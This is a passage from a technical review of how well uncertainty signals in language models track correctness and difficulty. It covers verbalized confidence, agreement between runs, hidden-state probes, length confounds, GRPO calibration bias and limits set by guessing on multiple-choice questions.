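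Michael and colleagues then built a test that let them vary the difficulty directly. They give a model a person's sex and minimum age, and it guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the average confidence was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%.

Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for chat models, although the two groups' guesses were about equally good. Their overconfidence also grew far less with difficulty, with an average slope of 0.168 against 0.732. However, the groups contain different models, and their slopes overlap, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a gentler slope than Claude Sonnet 4. The task also suits reasoning unusually well,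 because a model can work out the spread of human lifespans but can't work out in the same way whether it remembers an obscure date correctly.

Verbalized confidence may reflect more than an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four reasoning models state their confidence in an answer and later choose whether to keep the answer or replace it with "I don't know". In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.16. Some difference would arise even if confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, provided the model made its choice by comparing that estimate with a threshold. When Kumaran removed the part of ordinary models' verbalized confidence that answer probabilities could explain, the remainder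 still predicted the choice but no longer predicted correctness.

### Agreement in identical weights

Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off provides the cleanest evidence on agreement. The table reports the AUROC of agreement with eight samples per question. It pools the other benchmarks, which are AIME, AMC, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Questions | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
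|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other benchmarks | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3-32B | Other benchmarks | 0.830 | 0.893 |

Agreement was a better signal without reasoning than with it in all four rows. Althoubi gives three caveats. The version without reasoning does better on only three of the five benchmarks. No single benchmark shows a clear difference once sampling error is considered. Across all eight models and settings in the study, the reasoning ones are very slightly better on average.

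Pooling probably accounts for part of the gap on the other benchmarks. Without reasoning, Qwen3 fails most AIME problems and gives answers that vary from sample to sample, while it gets most MMLU-Pro questions right, so agreement gets a higher AUROC just from separating the two benchmarks. On GPQA alone, the AUROC was 0.742 with reasoning and 0.735 without for the 8B model, and 0.773 with and 0.772 without for the 32B model. Pooling can't explain the MATH-500 rows, where the gaps are smaller.

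AUROC can also fall without agreement becoming less reliable on any particular question. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Agreement ranks 80 scattered errors below right answers 95% of the time and 20 repeated errors below them 60% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.88. If reasoning corrects 60 of the scattered errors and changes nothing else, the AUROC falls to about 0.78. The user sees fewer wrong answers, but a larger share of them are repeated errors, which agreement is worse at detecting. Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike fits this account, though they also became more alike on questions that the model got wrong both with and without reasoning.

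### What rewards for right answers may contribute

Part of reasoning training rewards a model for right answers and gives nothing for wrong ones. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If it gives A with probability π, its average reward is

0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π,

which is highest when π is 1. The reward favours giving A every time, with an agreement of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6. The pretraining loss would be lowest at π = 0.6, where the model is calibrated. Verbalized confidence has no effect on this reward, so the training does nothing to correct a model that says 99% on every question.

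The training algorithm can add its own bias. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of events that involve chance, such as whether disturbing a gene will strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The true probability earns the highest reward on average, so training should produce calibrated predictions, but with GRPO it did not. Qwen3-4B ended with an ECE of 0.292 under GRPO, compared with 0.038 under PPO and 0.040 under RLOO, although accuracy was almost the same.

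Bereket and Leskovec traced the problem to a step in GRPO that divides each reward by the group's standard deviation after subtracting the group's average. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and a group contains three predictions, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, the three rewards are close together, and 0.9 receives a small bonus. If it doesn't, the rewards are far apart, and 0.9 receives a large penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation roughly doubles the penalty but multiplies the bonus by about ten. Without the division, the average advantages of the three predictions are −0.002, 0.023 and −0.021, so training favours 0.8. With it, they are −0.78, 0.08 and 0.70, so training favours 0.9. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, the ECE fell to 0.036.

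This experiment used a different kind of reward, so it does not show how right-or-wrong rewards affect calibration. Devic and colleagues' training runs are closer to that case. In those runs, verbalized confidence got worse even under Dr. GRPO, which also omits the division by the standard deviation. Something other than this bias must therefore have contributed, at least in the one small model they trained.

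### Which findings are compatible

The studies by Nakkiran and colleagues and by Yoon and colleagues use different baselines as well as different signals. Nakkiran and colleagues find that reasoning harms the calibration of base models, which are well calibrated to begin with. The ordinary models in Yoon and colleagues' study have already been post-trained, which tends to make models overconfident. Reasoning could correct some of that overconfidence and still leave a model less well calibrated than a base model that answers without reasoning.

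The disagreement between Yoon and colleagues and Mei and colleagues is mostly about how much reasoning a model does. Some reasoning lets a model consider rival answers, which improves calibration even when accuracy barely changes. Much more reasoning may only add support for an answer the model has already settled on. Yoon and colleagues found some evidence of this when they made reasoning models continue past their natural stopping point and calibration did not reliably improve.

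The two same-weights comparisons point in opposite directions, but they are also compatible. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's verbalized confidence ranked trivia answers better, and agreement between its runs ranked answers to mathematics problems slightly worse. Reasoning may settle some uncertainty within a single trace that would otherwise appear as disagreement between runs. When the model states its confidence, it can draw on that trace, which a count of final answers leaves out. This would also help explain why Del and colleagues gained so much by averaging the two signals. But the comparisons used different questions as well as different signals, so a proper test would measure both signals on the same questions, with the same weights, with reasoning on and off.

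## Whose difficulty do the signals track?

Calibration studies compare a score with correctness. Many users of label-free scores want to measure difficulty instead, to decide how long a model should work on a question or whether to train on it. A score could track difficulty for people, difficulty for the model, or something else, such as ambiguity in the question.

### Human difficulty in hidden states

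*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) tested whether 60 language models represent how hard people find a problem. It used problems from AMC and from Codeforces, a programming contest site, with difficulty ratings based on human results. The AMC ratings come from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together from who answered which questions correctly. A third set, GSM8K, has ratings based on language models' results.

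Linear probes were trained to predict a problem's difficulty rating from a model's hidden state after it had read the problem, using 500 rated problems each from AMC, Codeforces and GSM8K. On held-out problems, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty derived from models' performance. But the two kinds of ratings they compare cover different problems. GSM8K's grade-school problems probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems do. GSM8K's ratings also pool results from many models, so a probe that perfectly captured difficulty for one model might still fit them poorly.

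Even the two smallest models, with half a billion parameters each, had correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 on the AMC, though models that small can solve few competition problems. Estimating how hard a problem is for people evidently takes much less capability than solving it, so the AMC result doesn't show that the signals track what a model can solve.

### The same problems, rated both ways

The follow-up *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) removes the first weakness by using AMC problems for both kinds of difficulty. The researchers measured each model's own success rate and trained separate probes to predict that rate and the human rating. They ran gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. For comparison, they made predictions from the words in each problem alone. The table gives rank correlations on new problems.

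| Model | Human rating, probe | Human rating, words | Own success rate, probe | Own success rate, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

A problem's vocabulary predicts much of its difficulty for humans, and the hidden states add a moderate amount of information. Human and model difficulty also diverge as reasoning effort rises. The correlation between the human ratings and the probe's predicted difficulty for gpt-oss-20b fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. Over the same range, the model's accuracy on AMC rose from 60% to 84%, so it was solving many problems that students find hard.

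The fall from 0.58 to 0.40 is harder to interpret because the success rates are noisy, and no probe can predict that noise. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled gpt-oss-20b only five times per problem. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time will score five out of five in 59% of cases, making it look the same as one it always solves. High effort probably moves many problems into this range. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that difficulty labels based on 8 to 16 samples per problem reproduced with an agreement of only 0.63 to 0.73, and projected that an agreement of 0.90 would take 242 samples.

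Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the majority of five answers would be right. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. About four fifths of that fall comes from a set of 30 AIME problems, and the model got only two of them wrong at high effort. On AMC the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, it was 0.85 at low effort and 0.86 at high effort. More reasoning therefore makes success harder to predict on some benchmarks but not all.

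At every level of effort, the probe still predicted gpt-oss-20b's failures on AMC better than the human ratings did. Even an imperfect measure of how hard problems are for a model predicts its failures better than an accurate measure of how hard they are for students.

Trace length tracks both how hard people find a problem and how hard the model finds it. gpt-oss-20b wrote more on problems that people find hard, including problems well within its ability, and this tendency grew with reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's uncertainty. But in their data the model also succeeded less often when its traces were longer, and Devic and colleagues found that length helped somewhat to predict correctness even among problems with the same difficulty rating. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Probing the Difficulty Perception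 Mechanism of Large Language Models* that length is a poor measure of difficulty partly because models such as DeepSeek-R1 may reach the right answer early and then continue to explore other approaches.

### Finding difficulty without labels

All of these probes learned from labels, either human ratings or graded answers. They show that hidden states contain information about difficulty and that a simple formula can extract it from hundreds of labeled examples, but not that anyone could find it without those labels. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and the labels determine how to weight them.

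The simplest label-free alternative is to ask the model which questions are hard for it. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked 15 models to rank four MMLU questions at a time from easiest to hardest for themselves. Questions the model got wrong counted as harder than those it got right, and the number of tokens in the answer broke ties. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, where chance is 50%. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3%, against 68.7% for four comparable models without reasoning.

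This tests knowledge of correctness less than it seems to. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly, so in roughly four pairs out of five, both answers were right or both were wrong. Token counts alone determined the order of those pairs, so a model could do fairly well by predicting which answers would be long.

Models are also poor judges of difficulty for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' difficulty estimates agreed more with one another than with students' results, and that larger models did no better. Difficulty derived from the models' own right and wrong answers matched students' difficulty even less well, because many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models. If several models agree that a question is hard, that is therefore weak evidence that people find it hard.

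Token entropy may not track the difficulty that probes measure, either. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on human difficulty ratings and applied it to each token as a model generated text. The tokens it marked as difficult differed substantially from those with high entropy. This was a case study, so it doesn't show how often the two measures disagree.

### A probe trained on output length

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, used response length in tokens instead of difficulty ratings. They measured it by running Qwen3.5-4B twice on each of 497 competition problems, without checking its answers. They then trained probes on the hidden states of four small reasoning models to predict the logarithm of this length. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.79 with the observed lengths.

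All four probes learned to predict the length of Qwen's traces, and their readings had pairwise rank correlations of at least 0.93. The probes measure a property of the problem that all four models represent, rather than how hard the problem is for each model.

Ishraq and colleagues used the probes to predict how robust a model's success was on problems it had solved every time. They counted a success as robust if accuracy barely fell when someone reworded the problem or added a contradictory premise, which makes "no solution exists" the right response. They predicted that success on easier problems would be more robust. On 34 labeled cases from the four models, their predictions were right 28 times, compared with 24 for predicting from the length of the problem's text and 18 for always giving the same prediction for each model.

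The AUROC was 0.88 on these 34 cases (95% interval 0.71 to 1.00) but 0.35 on another 137 cases, from MATH (0.25 to 0.45). The relation had reversed on MATH, where success on easier problems was less robust. Ishraq and colleagues had also chosen the original direction after looking at the same 34 cases, and they set each model's threshold by submitting constant predictions to a competition and working backwards from the scores. Although the training needed no labels, both choices depended on them.

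It is unclear whether models use the directions that such probes find. Ishraq and colleagues pushed Qwen's hidden states along the difficulty direction at one layer, which changed the probe's readings at later layers but not how long the model reasoned. When Lugoloobi and Russell pushed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy", it became more accurate and wrote less. At least some of this gain came from cases where the model would otherwise have repeated one word until it reached the length limit, so the push may have done more to prevent this repetition than to change the model's estimate of difficulty.

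### Agreement as a selector of training problems

Researchers who train reasoning models often use agreement among a model's answers to measure a problem's difficulty. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same reward, so trainers look for problems of intermediate difficulty. *DiSCTT* (2026) classifies a problem as easy if agreement reaches a fixed threshold and hard otherwise, and repeats this as the model changes.

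Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, also use agreement to generate problems. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and another, the Solver, answers each of them ten times. If a is the agreement among the Solver's answers, the Challenger's reward before a penalty for repetition is

1 − 2|a − 1/2|,

which is highest when half the answers match. The Solver then trains on problems for which three to seven of the ten answers match, with the majority answer standing in for the correct one. Huang and colleagues call a the Solver's "empirical accuracy", but no correct answer enters the calculation.

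In *sGPO*, Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared the agreement among Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers with its true success rate on 14,116 mathematics problems, using eight answers per problem. They sorted the problems into groups by each measure, and 92% of those in the highest-agreement group were also in the group with the highest success rate. The next table covers the other three groups and assumes that the paper used the same cut-offs for both measures.

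| Size of the largest matching group, out of eight answers | Problems never solved | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 1,143 | 21% |
| 2 | 1,569 | 44% |
| 1 | 2,504 | 70% |

Agreement orders these problems fairly well by how hard they are for the model. But it can't identify the ones the model never solves, because some answer always has the largest share. Sudalairaj and colleagues attribute the unsolved problems in all three groups to consistent wrong answers. This can't be true of the last row, where no two answers matched and the model gave eight different wrong answers to each unsolved problem.

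Training needs an answer as well as a difficulty estimate, and the majority answer becomes less reliable as problems get harder. In *AERO* (2026), another system in which a model writes its own problems, the accuracy of majority answers fell to 35.06% by the last of five rounds as the problems became harder. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports a similarly steep fall across difficulty levels when a model labels problems without updating itself between rounds.

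Selecting by agreement can still help. When Huang and colleagues removed their filter, Qwen3-4B's average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning. But with the whole procedure, performance rose at first and then declined in every model they tested, after one round for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and after three for one with 4 billion. Wrong majority answers are one possible cause of the decline.

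### Why agreement fades on long problems

A long problem can produce low agreement even if each step is fairly easy for the language model. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple mathematical model where a problem has k steps and the language model gets each one right with probability p > 1/2. Mistakes at different steps are independent, and two runs reach the same final answer only if they agree at every step.

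Two runs match on a single step with probability at most p² + (1 − p)², by the earlier formula for matching runs. This is at most p when p is at least one half, so two whole runs match with probability at most pᵏ. Under the same assumptions, the most probable final answer is the one with every step right. Its probability is exactly pᵏ, which is also the agreement we would see across a very large number of samples.

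| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

With a 90% chance of getting each step right, agreement over 20 steps is about 0.12. The right answer would still win a vote over enough runs, but it would appear more than once in eight runs only about a quarter of the time. If the language model checked its work and caught half of its slips, the chance at each step would rise to 95% and agreement would triple to 0.36. A modest improvement in checking can therefore make a long problem look much easier.

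In this simple model, agreement equals the success rate, so with enough samples it measures difficulty for the language model perfectly. This result depends on assumptions that, as Chen and colleagues note, exclude systematic and correlated errors. A misreading that recurs in every run would violate those assumptions. Runs that take different steps can also reach the same answer. With only two possible answers, agreement can't fall below one half, however many steps the problem has.

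Real problems fit the pattern only in part. Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers from Qwen3-4B, without its thinking mode, to each of 29,434 mathematics problems. On 9,218 of them, at most six of the eight answers matched. On 28% of these 9,218 problems, no answer appeared in at least half of the runs, and on the rest, the majority answer was right only 69% of the time. The model then wrote simpler problems related to the 9,218. Agreement averaged 0.77 on the simpler problems and 0.54 on the originals. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the researchers chose the originals for their low agreement on those same runs.

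### Hard, ambiguous or consistently wrong

Low agreement is most likely to mean that a problem is hard for the model when the problem has one clear answer, it takes many steps, and the model's mistakes differ between runs. Problems from established competitions usually have one clear answer. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) found that a model's answers varied more on problems with higher difficulty labels, especially among wrong answers. It also notes that problems with the same label can differ in difficulty for a model, so agreement and the label are not interchangeable.

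When a problem comes from an unchecked source, low agreement may mean that the problem is faulty. Huang and colleagues warn that very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or ill-posed problem. Chen and colleagues provide evidence for this from 27,563 simpler problems that Qwen3-4B wrote in thinking mode. They kept a problem only if at least six of eight attempts agreed and it met two minor conditions. Claude Opus 5 then solved and assessed the problems, judging 87% of the kept ones to be well-posed, with exactly one answer, but only 37% of the rejected ones. About four fifths of the rejections were for low agreement. No person checked these judgments, but Claude Opus 5 solved 93.5% of a separate set of harder problems with known answers. Low agreement on model-written problems therefore indicates a bad problem more often than a hard one.

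A hard problem can also produce high agreement if it leads most attempts to the same wrong answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the right answer is 296, but six of the eight attempts make the same mistake, so the agreement on a wrong answer is 0.75. A selector based on agreement would class this problem as easier than a long calculation that the model gets right half the time.

Training may make such cases more common. Zhou and colleagues found that during GRPO training the average token probability rose close to 100% in both wrong and right responses. They also note that responses to the same question tend to fail in similar ways, so extra attempts find a right answer less often than independent attempts would. On a problem it never solves, a model could therefore begin training with scattered answers and end by repeating one wrong answer. Agreement among its answers would rise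 towards 1, as if the problem had become easy, while its success rate stayed at 0.

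## What remains after length, answer format and grading are controlled?

A score can rank a model's right answers above its wrong ones, and so reach a high AUROC, even if it contains no information about the model's own reliability. This can happen when the test mixes easy and hard datasets or when the grader penalizes long answers. Researchers can check for most of these confounds. In those checks, some signals lose almost all their ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while agreement loses little.

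### Pooling easy and hard datasets

Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right on an easy dataset and 30% on a hard one, with 100 questions in each. An uncertainty method gives every easy answer a score of 0.8 and every hard answer a score of 0.4. Within either dataset, the score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Pooling the datasets gives 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs. In 6,300 pairs (90 × 70), the right answer is from the easy dataset and the wrong one from the hard dataset, so the right answer scores higher. The reverse holds in 300 pairs, and the other 3,000 are ties. The pooled AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 3,000/2) / 9,600, or 0.81. The score contains information only about which dataset a question came from, which a user can usually tell by reading the question.

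The remedy is to compute AUROC within each dataset and average the results. Agreement, measured by the entropy of a model's eight final answers, does well on this test. In Althoubi's data, its average AUROC was between 0.828 and 0.879 for all eight models and settings, and its AUROC on a single benchmark never fell below 0.599. The entropy of the tokens in the answer did much worse, with averages between 0.453 and 0.621. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, its AUROC ranged from 0.389 on MATH-500 to 0.803 on AIME, so a test on AIME alone would have suggested that token entropy works well.

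Averaging over datasets doesn't control for the mix of questions within each dataset. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, and a score that depends only on the subject can still beat chance on it. The question-only predictor described earlier is a better control here because it measures everything that can be predicted from the question alone.

### Length in both the score and the grader

Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris". ROUGE-L F1, a common grading formula, measures how much the words of the two texts overlap. The response contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 2 × 1 × (1/6) / (1 + 1/6) = 0.29. A grader with a pass mark of 0.5 would mark this correct answer wrong but accept "Paris" alone.

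When the uncertainty score is based on the probability of the whole response, longer responses look less certain because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. The grader also penalizes length, so predicting the grader's mistakes improves the score's measured performance.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of grading, using four models and four sets of questions. When the grader compared words or embeddings, counting the tokens in a response was competitive with the uncertainty methods. When a language model did the grading, the token count came last. Four people also judged each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them best. Santilli and colleagues list Kuhn and colleagues' original study of semantic entropy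 among those that used ROUGE-L, which compares words, so the AUROCs in that study may include some of this length bias.

Most tests of reasoning models avoid the problem because the grader is given only the final answer, not the trace, and in mathematics and multiple choice it usually checks for an exact match. Althoubi found an exception with Gemma-3-12B. In 7% of its GPQA outputs, the model gave something other than an option letter, typically a value it had calculated, and the grader counted these outputs as wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the same model's longer outputs were more likely to contain an unusable answer (correlation 0.475). Some of the errors that length predicted were therefore only failures to follow the answer format.

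### Taking length out of a score

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) removes the effect of length by fitting a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the number of tokens, then subtracting the prediction from the score. The fit needs no correctness labels. Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty of 0.2 at 1,000 tokens and 0.6 at 5,000. A 5,000-token output with a score of 0.7 is left with 0.1, and a 1,000-token output with a score of 0.4 is left with 0.2, so the shorter output now ranks as less certain.

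Dividing by length is simpler, but it can overcorrect. When Vashurin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty scores based on the probability of the whole output rose with length, while scores averaged over tokens fell.

Counts of hedging words lose most of their predictive value when researchers control for length. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500, and the count had an AUROC of 0.807. Subtracting what length predicted, using ranks instead of raw values, lowered the AUROC to 0.474, while dividing the count by length lowered it to 0.611. Whether any signal remains therefore depends on the correction used.

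The same subtraction lowered the AUROC of Gemma-3-12B's hedge count from 0.467 to 0.148. Ties in the hedge count are a more likely explanation than a link between hedging and right answers at a given length. Gemma-3-12B is not a reasoning model and may seldom hedge. If most of its outputs contain no hedges, subtracting length ranks those outputs in reverse order of length. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so the reverse ranking would score about 0.11.

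Comparing outputs of similar length avoids that artifact. Braun and colleagues sorted each model's outputs on each benchmark into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table shows the averages over their three reasoning models and four benchmarks.

| Score | All outputs | Outputs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
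| Repeated passes with slightly altered weights | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Direction in the hidden states, fitted with correctness labels | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Doubt directions times average token entropy | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Semantic entropy lost only 0.018 after matching, so disagreement among sampled answers measures more than response length. The repeated-pass method looked better than semantic entropy before matching but clearly worse afterwards. Across the three models, counting distinct doubt words had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.63 before matching and 0.52 to 0.59 after. This agrees with Althoubi's result for hedges, although the count was already weak before matching.

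Using only a few length groups leaves some of the confound in place, because lengths still vary within each group. *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems in which several language models work together, used four length groups instead of ten, and length alone still had an AUROC of 0.560 within them. The study also fitted a regression that predicts correctness from response probability and length, then added the new uncertainty score. This raised the AUROC by about 0.04 on average, and the gain was significant in 14 of 20 settings.

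### Padding a trace while the answer stays fixed

Outputs matched by length may still differ in other ways, so Braun and colleagues changed the length directly. They had Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, with an empty reasoning trace. They then filled the trace with counting ("1, 2, 3, ...") for up to 20,000 tokens and made the model repeat the same answer. At every length they checked that this answer was still the model's most probable continuation. Counting gives the model no new evidence about the answer, so any change in a score comes from the padding.

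Scores that sum uncertainty over tokens rose steadily, because each number in the counting text added a little more uncertainty. Scores that average over tokens fell, because the counting text was very predictable to the model and lowered the average. The alignment with doubt directions, which the method measures at one point after the trace, changed modestly and then levelled off.

This favours reading the hidden state at a fixed point, but padding can still affect the full U-Space score, which multiplies the alignment by average token entropy, and padding lowered that entropy. A model that learned to fill its traces with predictable text would therefore look more certain. The test also used easy questions and text that no model would naturally write, so it shows how the scores respond to filler, but not how much natural variation in length distorts them. The test leaves out semantic entropy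 because measuring it requires drawing new answers, and the answer had to stay fixed.

### Whether length is part of the uncertainty

The uncertainty that researchers want to measure may itself cause long traces. A model that can't find a solution tries one method after another and writes more. Controlling for length would then remove evidence that the answer is doubtful.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) conclude that long traces are a sign of struggle in two DeepSeek models and mostly a matter of style in QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They gave each model 150 MATH-500 problems, three times each, and sorted its traces into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its best tenth, which contained fairly short traces, and 44.4% of the time in its longest. Between the same two points, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 24.4% for a smaller model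 trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but only from 93.3% to 73.3% for QwQ-32B. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right 84.4% of the time in its longest tenth, more often than in any of the six tenths before it.

Part of that contrast may come from unfinished traces. The study set a limit of 8,192 tokens, but Qwen3's longest traces averaged 8,898 words, which should not have fit within that limit. If the limit cut off DeepSeek's longest traces but not Qwen3's, some of DeepSeek's failures are traces that ended before the model gave an answer.

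Vashurin and colleagues accept the objection for tasks where longer outputs really are worse, such as GSM8K. They fit another line that predicts quality from length and subtract that prediction too. In the earlier example, suppose this line predicts an accuracy of 0.9 at 1,000 tokens and 0.5 at 5,000. The long output's uncertainty becomes 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and the short one's 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so the long output again ranks as less certain. But fitting this line needs correctness labels, so the corrected score is no longer label-free.

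The right control depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to find doubtful answers should keep any length effect that predicts errors. But to claim that a score detects doubt, or that it is worth generating ten samples to compute, one has to show that it improves error prediction beyond token count, which requires no extra samples. Semantic entropy and the U-Space score do so in Braun and colleagues' data, while hedge counts add little or nothing in Althoubi's.

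### Open answers and multiple choice

The value of length also depends on the kind of question. In Althoubi's data, the AUROC of length was between 0.757 and 0.965 on mathematics with open answers, but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. On MATH-500, length worked about equally well for models that were reasoning (0.872 on average) and models that were not (0.878). It worked best for Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training. Devic and colleagues had concluded that reasoning training is what makes length informative. Althoubi attributes the difference between the two studies to answer format.

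Answer format can't be the whole explanation. Althoubi's open questions are all mathematics, and the multiple-choice ones mostly cover other subjects, so format and subject change together. Devic and colleagues found that on one set of open-answer trivia questions, an ordinary model's longer responses were more often right. The important factor is probably how much the questions vary in the working they need. Solutions to competition problems range from two lines to several pages, while recalling a name takes about the same space whether or not the name is right. A cleaner test would put the same questions to the same models with and without the answer options.

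### Shuffled options

On multiple-choice questions, a model's answers can also agree across runs for reasons unrelated to the content. A model that defaults to the letter C when it can't solve a question will return C in run after run, so its agreement will be close to 1. Shuffling the options exposes this, because a model that can solve the question will choose the correct answer's new letter.

Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, sampling 50 answers with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders. The accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29 for gpt-4.1-mini and from 0.46 to 0.39 for gpt-4.1. In all orders, both models chose D about 15% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had no position preference. The majority answer had the same content in every order on 35% of the questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. On the other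 questions, agreement among samples in a single order partly reflected the option's position.

The fall in accuracy is harder to explain than the preference for certain letters. Each letter was correct for 12 of the 48 questions in the original order, so avoiding D should have lowered accuracy about as much before the shuffle as after it. Chance may account for some of the fall, since the 95% intervals for gpt-4.1-mini (0.35 to 0.65 and 0.19 to 0.41) overlap. The model may also have memorized some answers by letter.

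Shuffling the options doesn't remove cues that belong to the options themselves, such as their length. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that models that take images as well as text tend to choose longer options, especially when the options are hard to tell apart. A model with this bias would choose the same wrong option in every order, so its answers would still agree after shuffling.

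### The limit set by guessing

Even a perfect uncertainty score can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. This limits the AUROC that any score can reach on multiple-choice questions, and Althoubi derives the limit from a model's accuracy. Assume that the model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If a guess is right with probability c, the accuracy is

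a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Lucky guesses then make up a share g = (1 − K)c / a of the right answers. The best possible score ranks every known answer above every wrong one, but a lucky guess beats a wrong guess only half the time. The limit is therefore

(1 − g) + g/2 = 1 − g/2.

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA, counting only usable answers. With four options, c is 0.25, so K = 0.136 / 0.75 = 0.181. The model guesses on the other 0.819 of the questions and gets a quarter of those right, which is 0.205 of all questions. Lucky guesses therefore make up 0.205 / 0.386, or 53%, of its right answers, and the AUROC limit is 1 − 0.53/2 = 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is poor, but less so against this limit than against a maximum of 1.

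| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Limit | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | GPQA, 4 options | 0.386 | 0.735 | 0.605 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | GPQA, 4 options | 0.508 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | GPQA, 4 options | 0.629 | 0.902 | 0.742 |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU-Pro, 10 options | 0.733 | 0.980 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | MMLU-Pro, 10 options | 0.760 | 0.982 | 0.852 |
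| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | MMLU-Pro, 10 options | 0.833 | 0.989 | 0.723 |

The limit explains part of Gemma's improvement from GPQA to MMLU-Pro. It doesn't explain why agreement is weaker on MMLU-Pro when Qwen3-8B reasons, because the two limits are almost the same. The 95% intervals for those two AUROCs, 0.67 to 0.79 and 0.81 to 0.89, do not overlap, although Althoubi cautions generally that no single benchmark shows a clear difference.

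Gemma does not guess evenly. If it did, two wrong answers to the same GPQA question would match a third of the time, since there are three wrong options, but they matched 62% of the time. Real models have partial knowledge and misconceptions, which move the limit in opposite directions.

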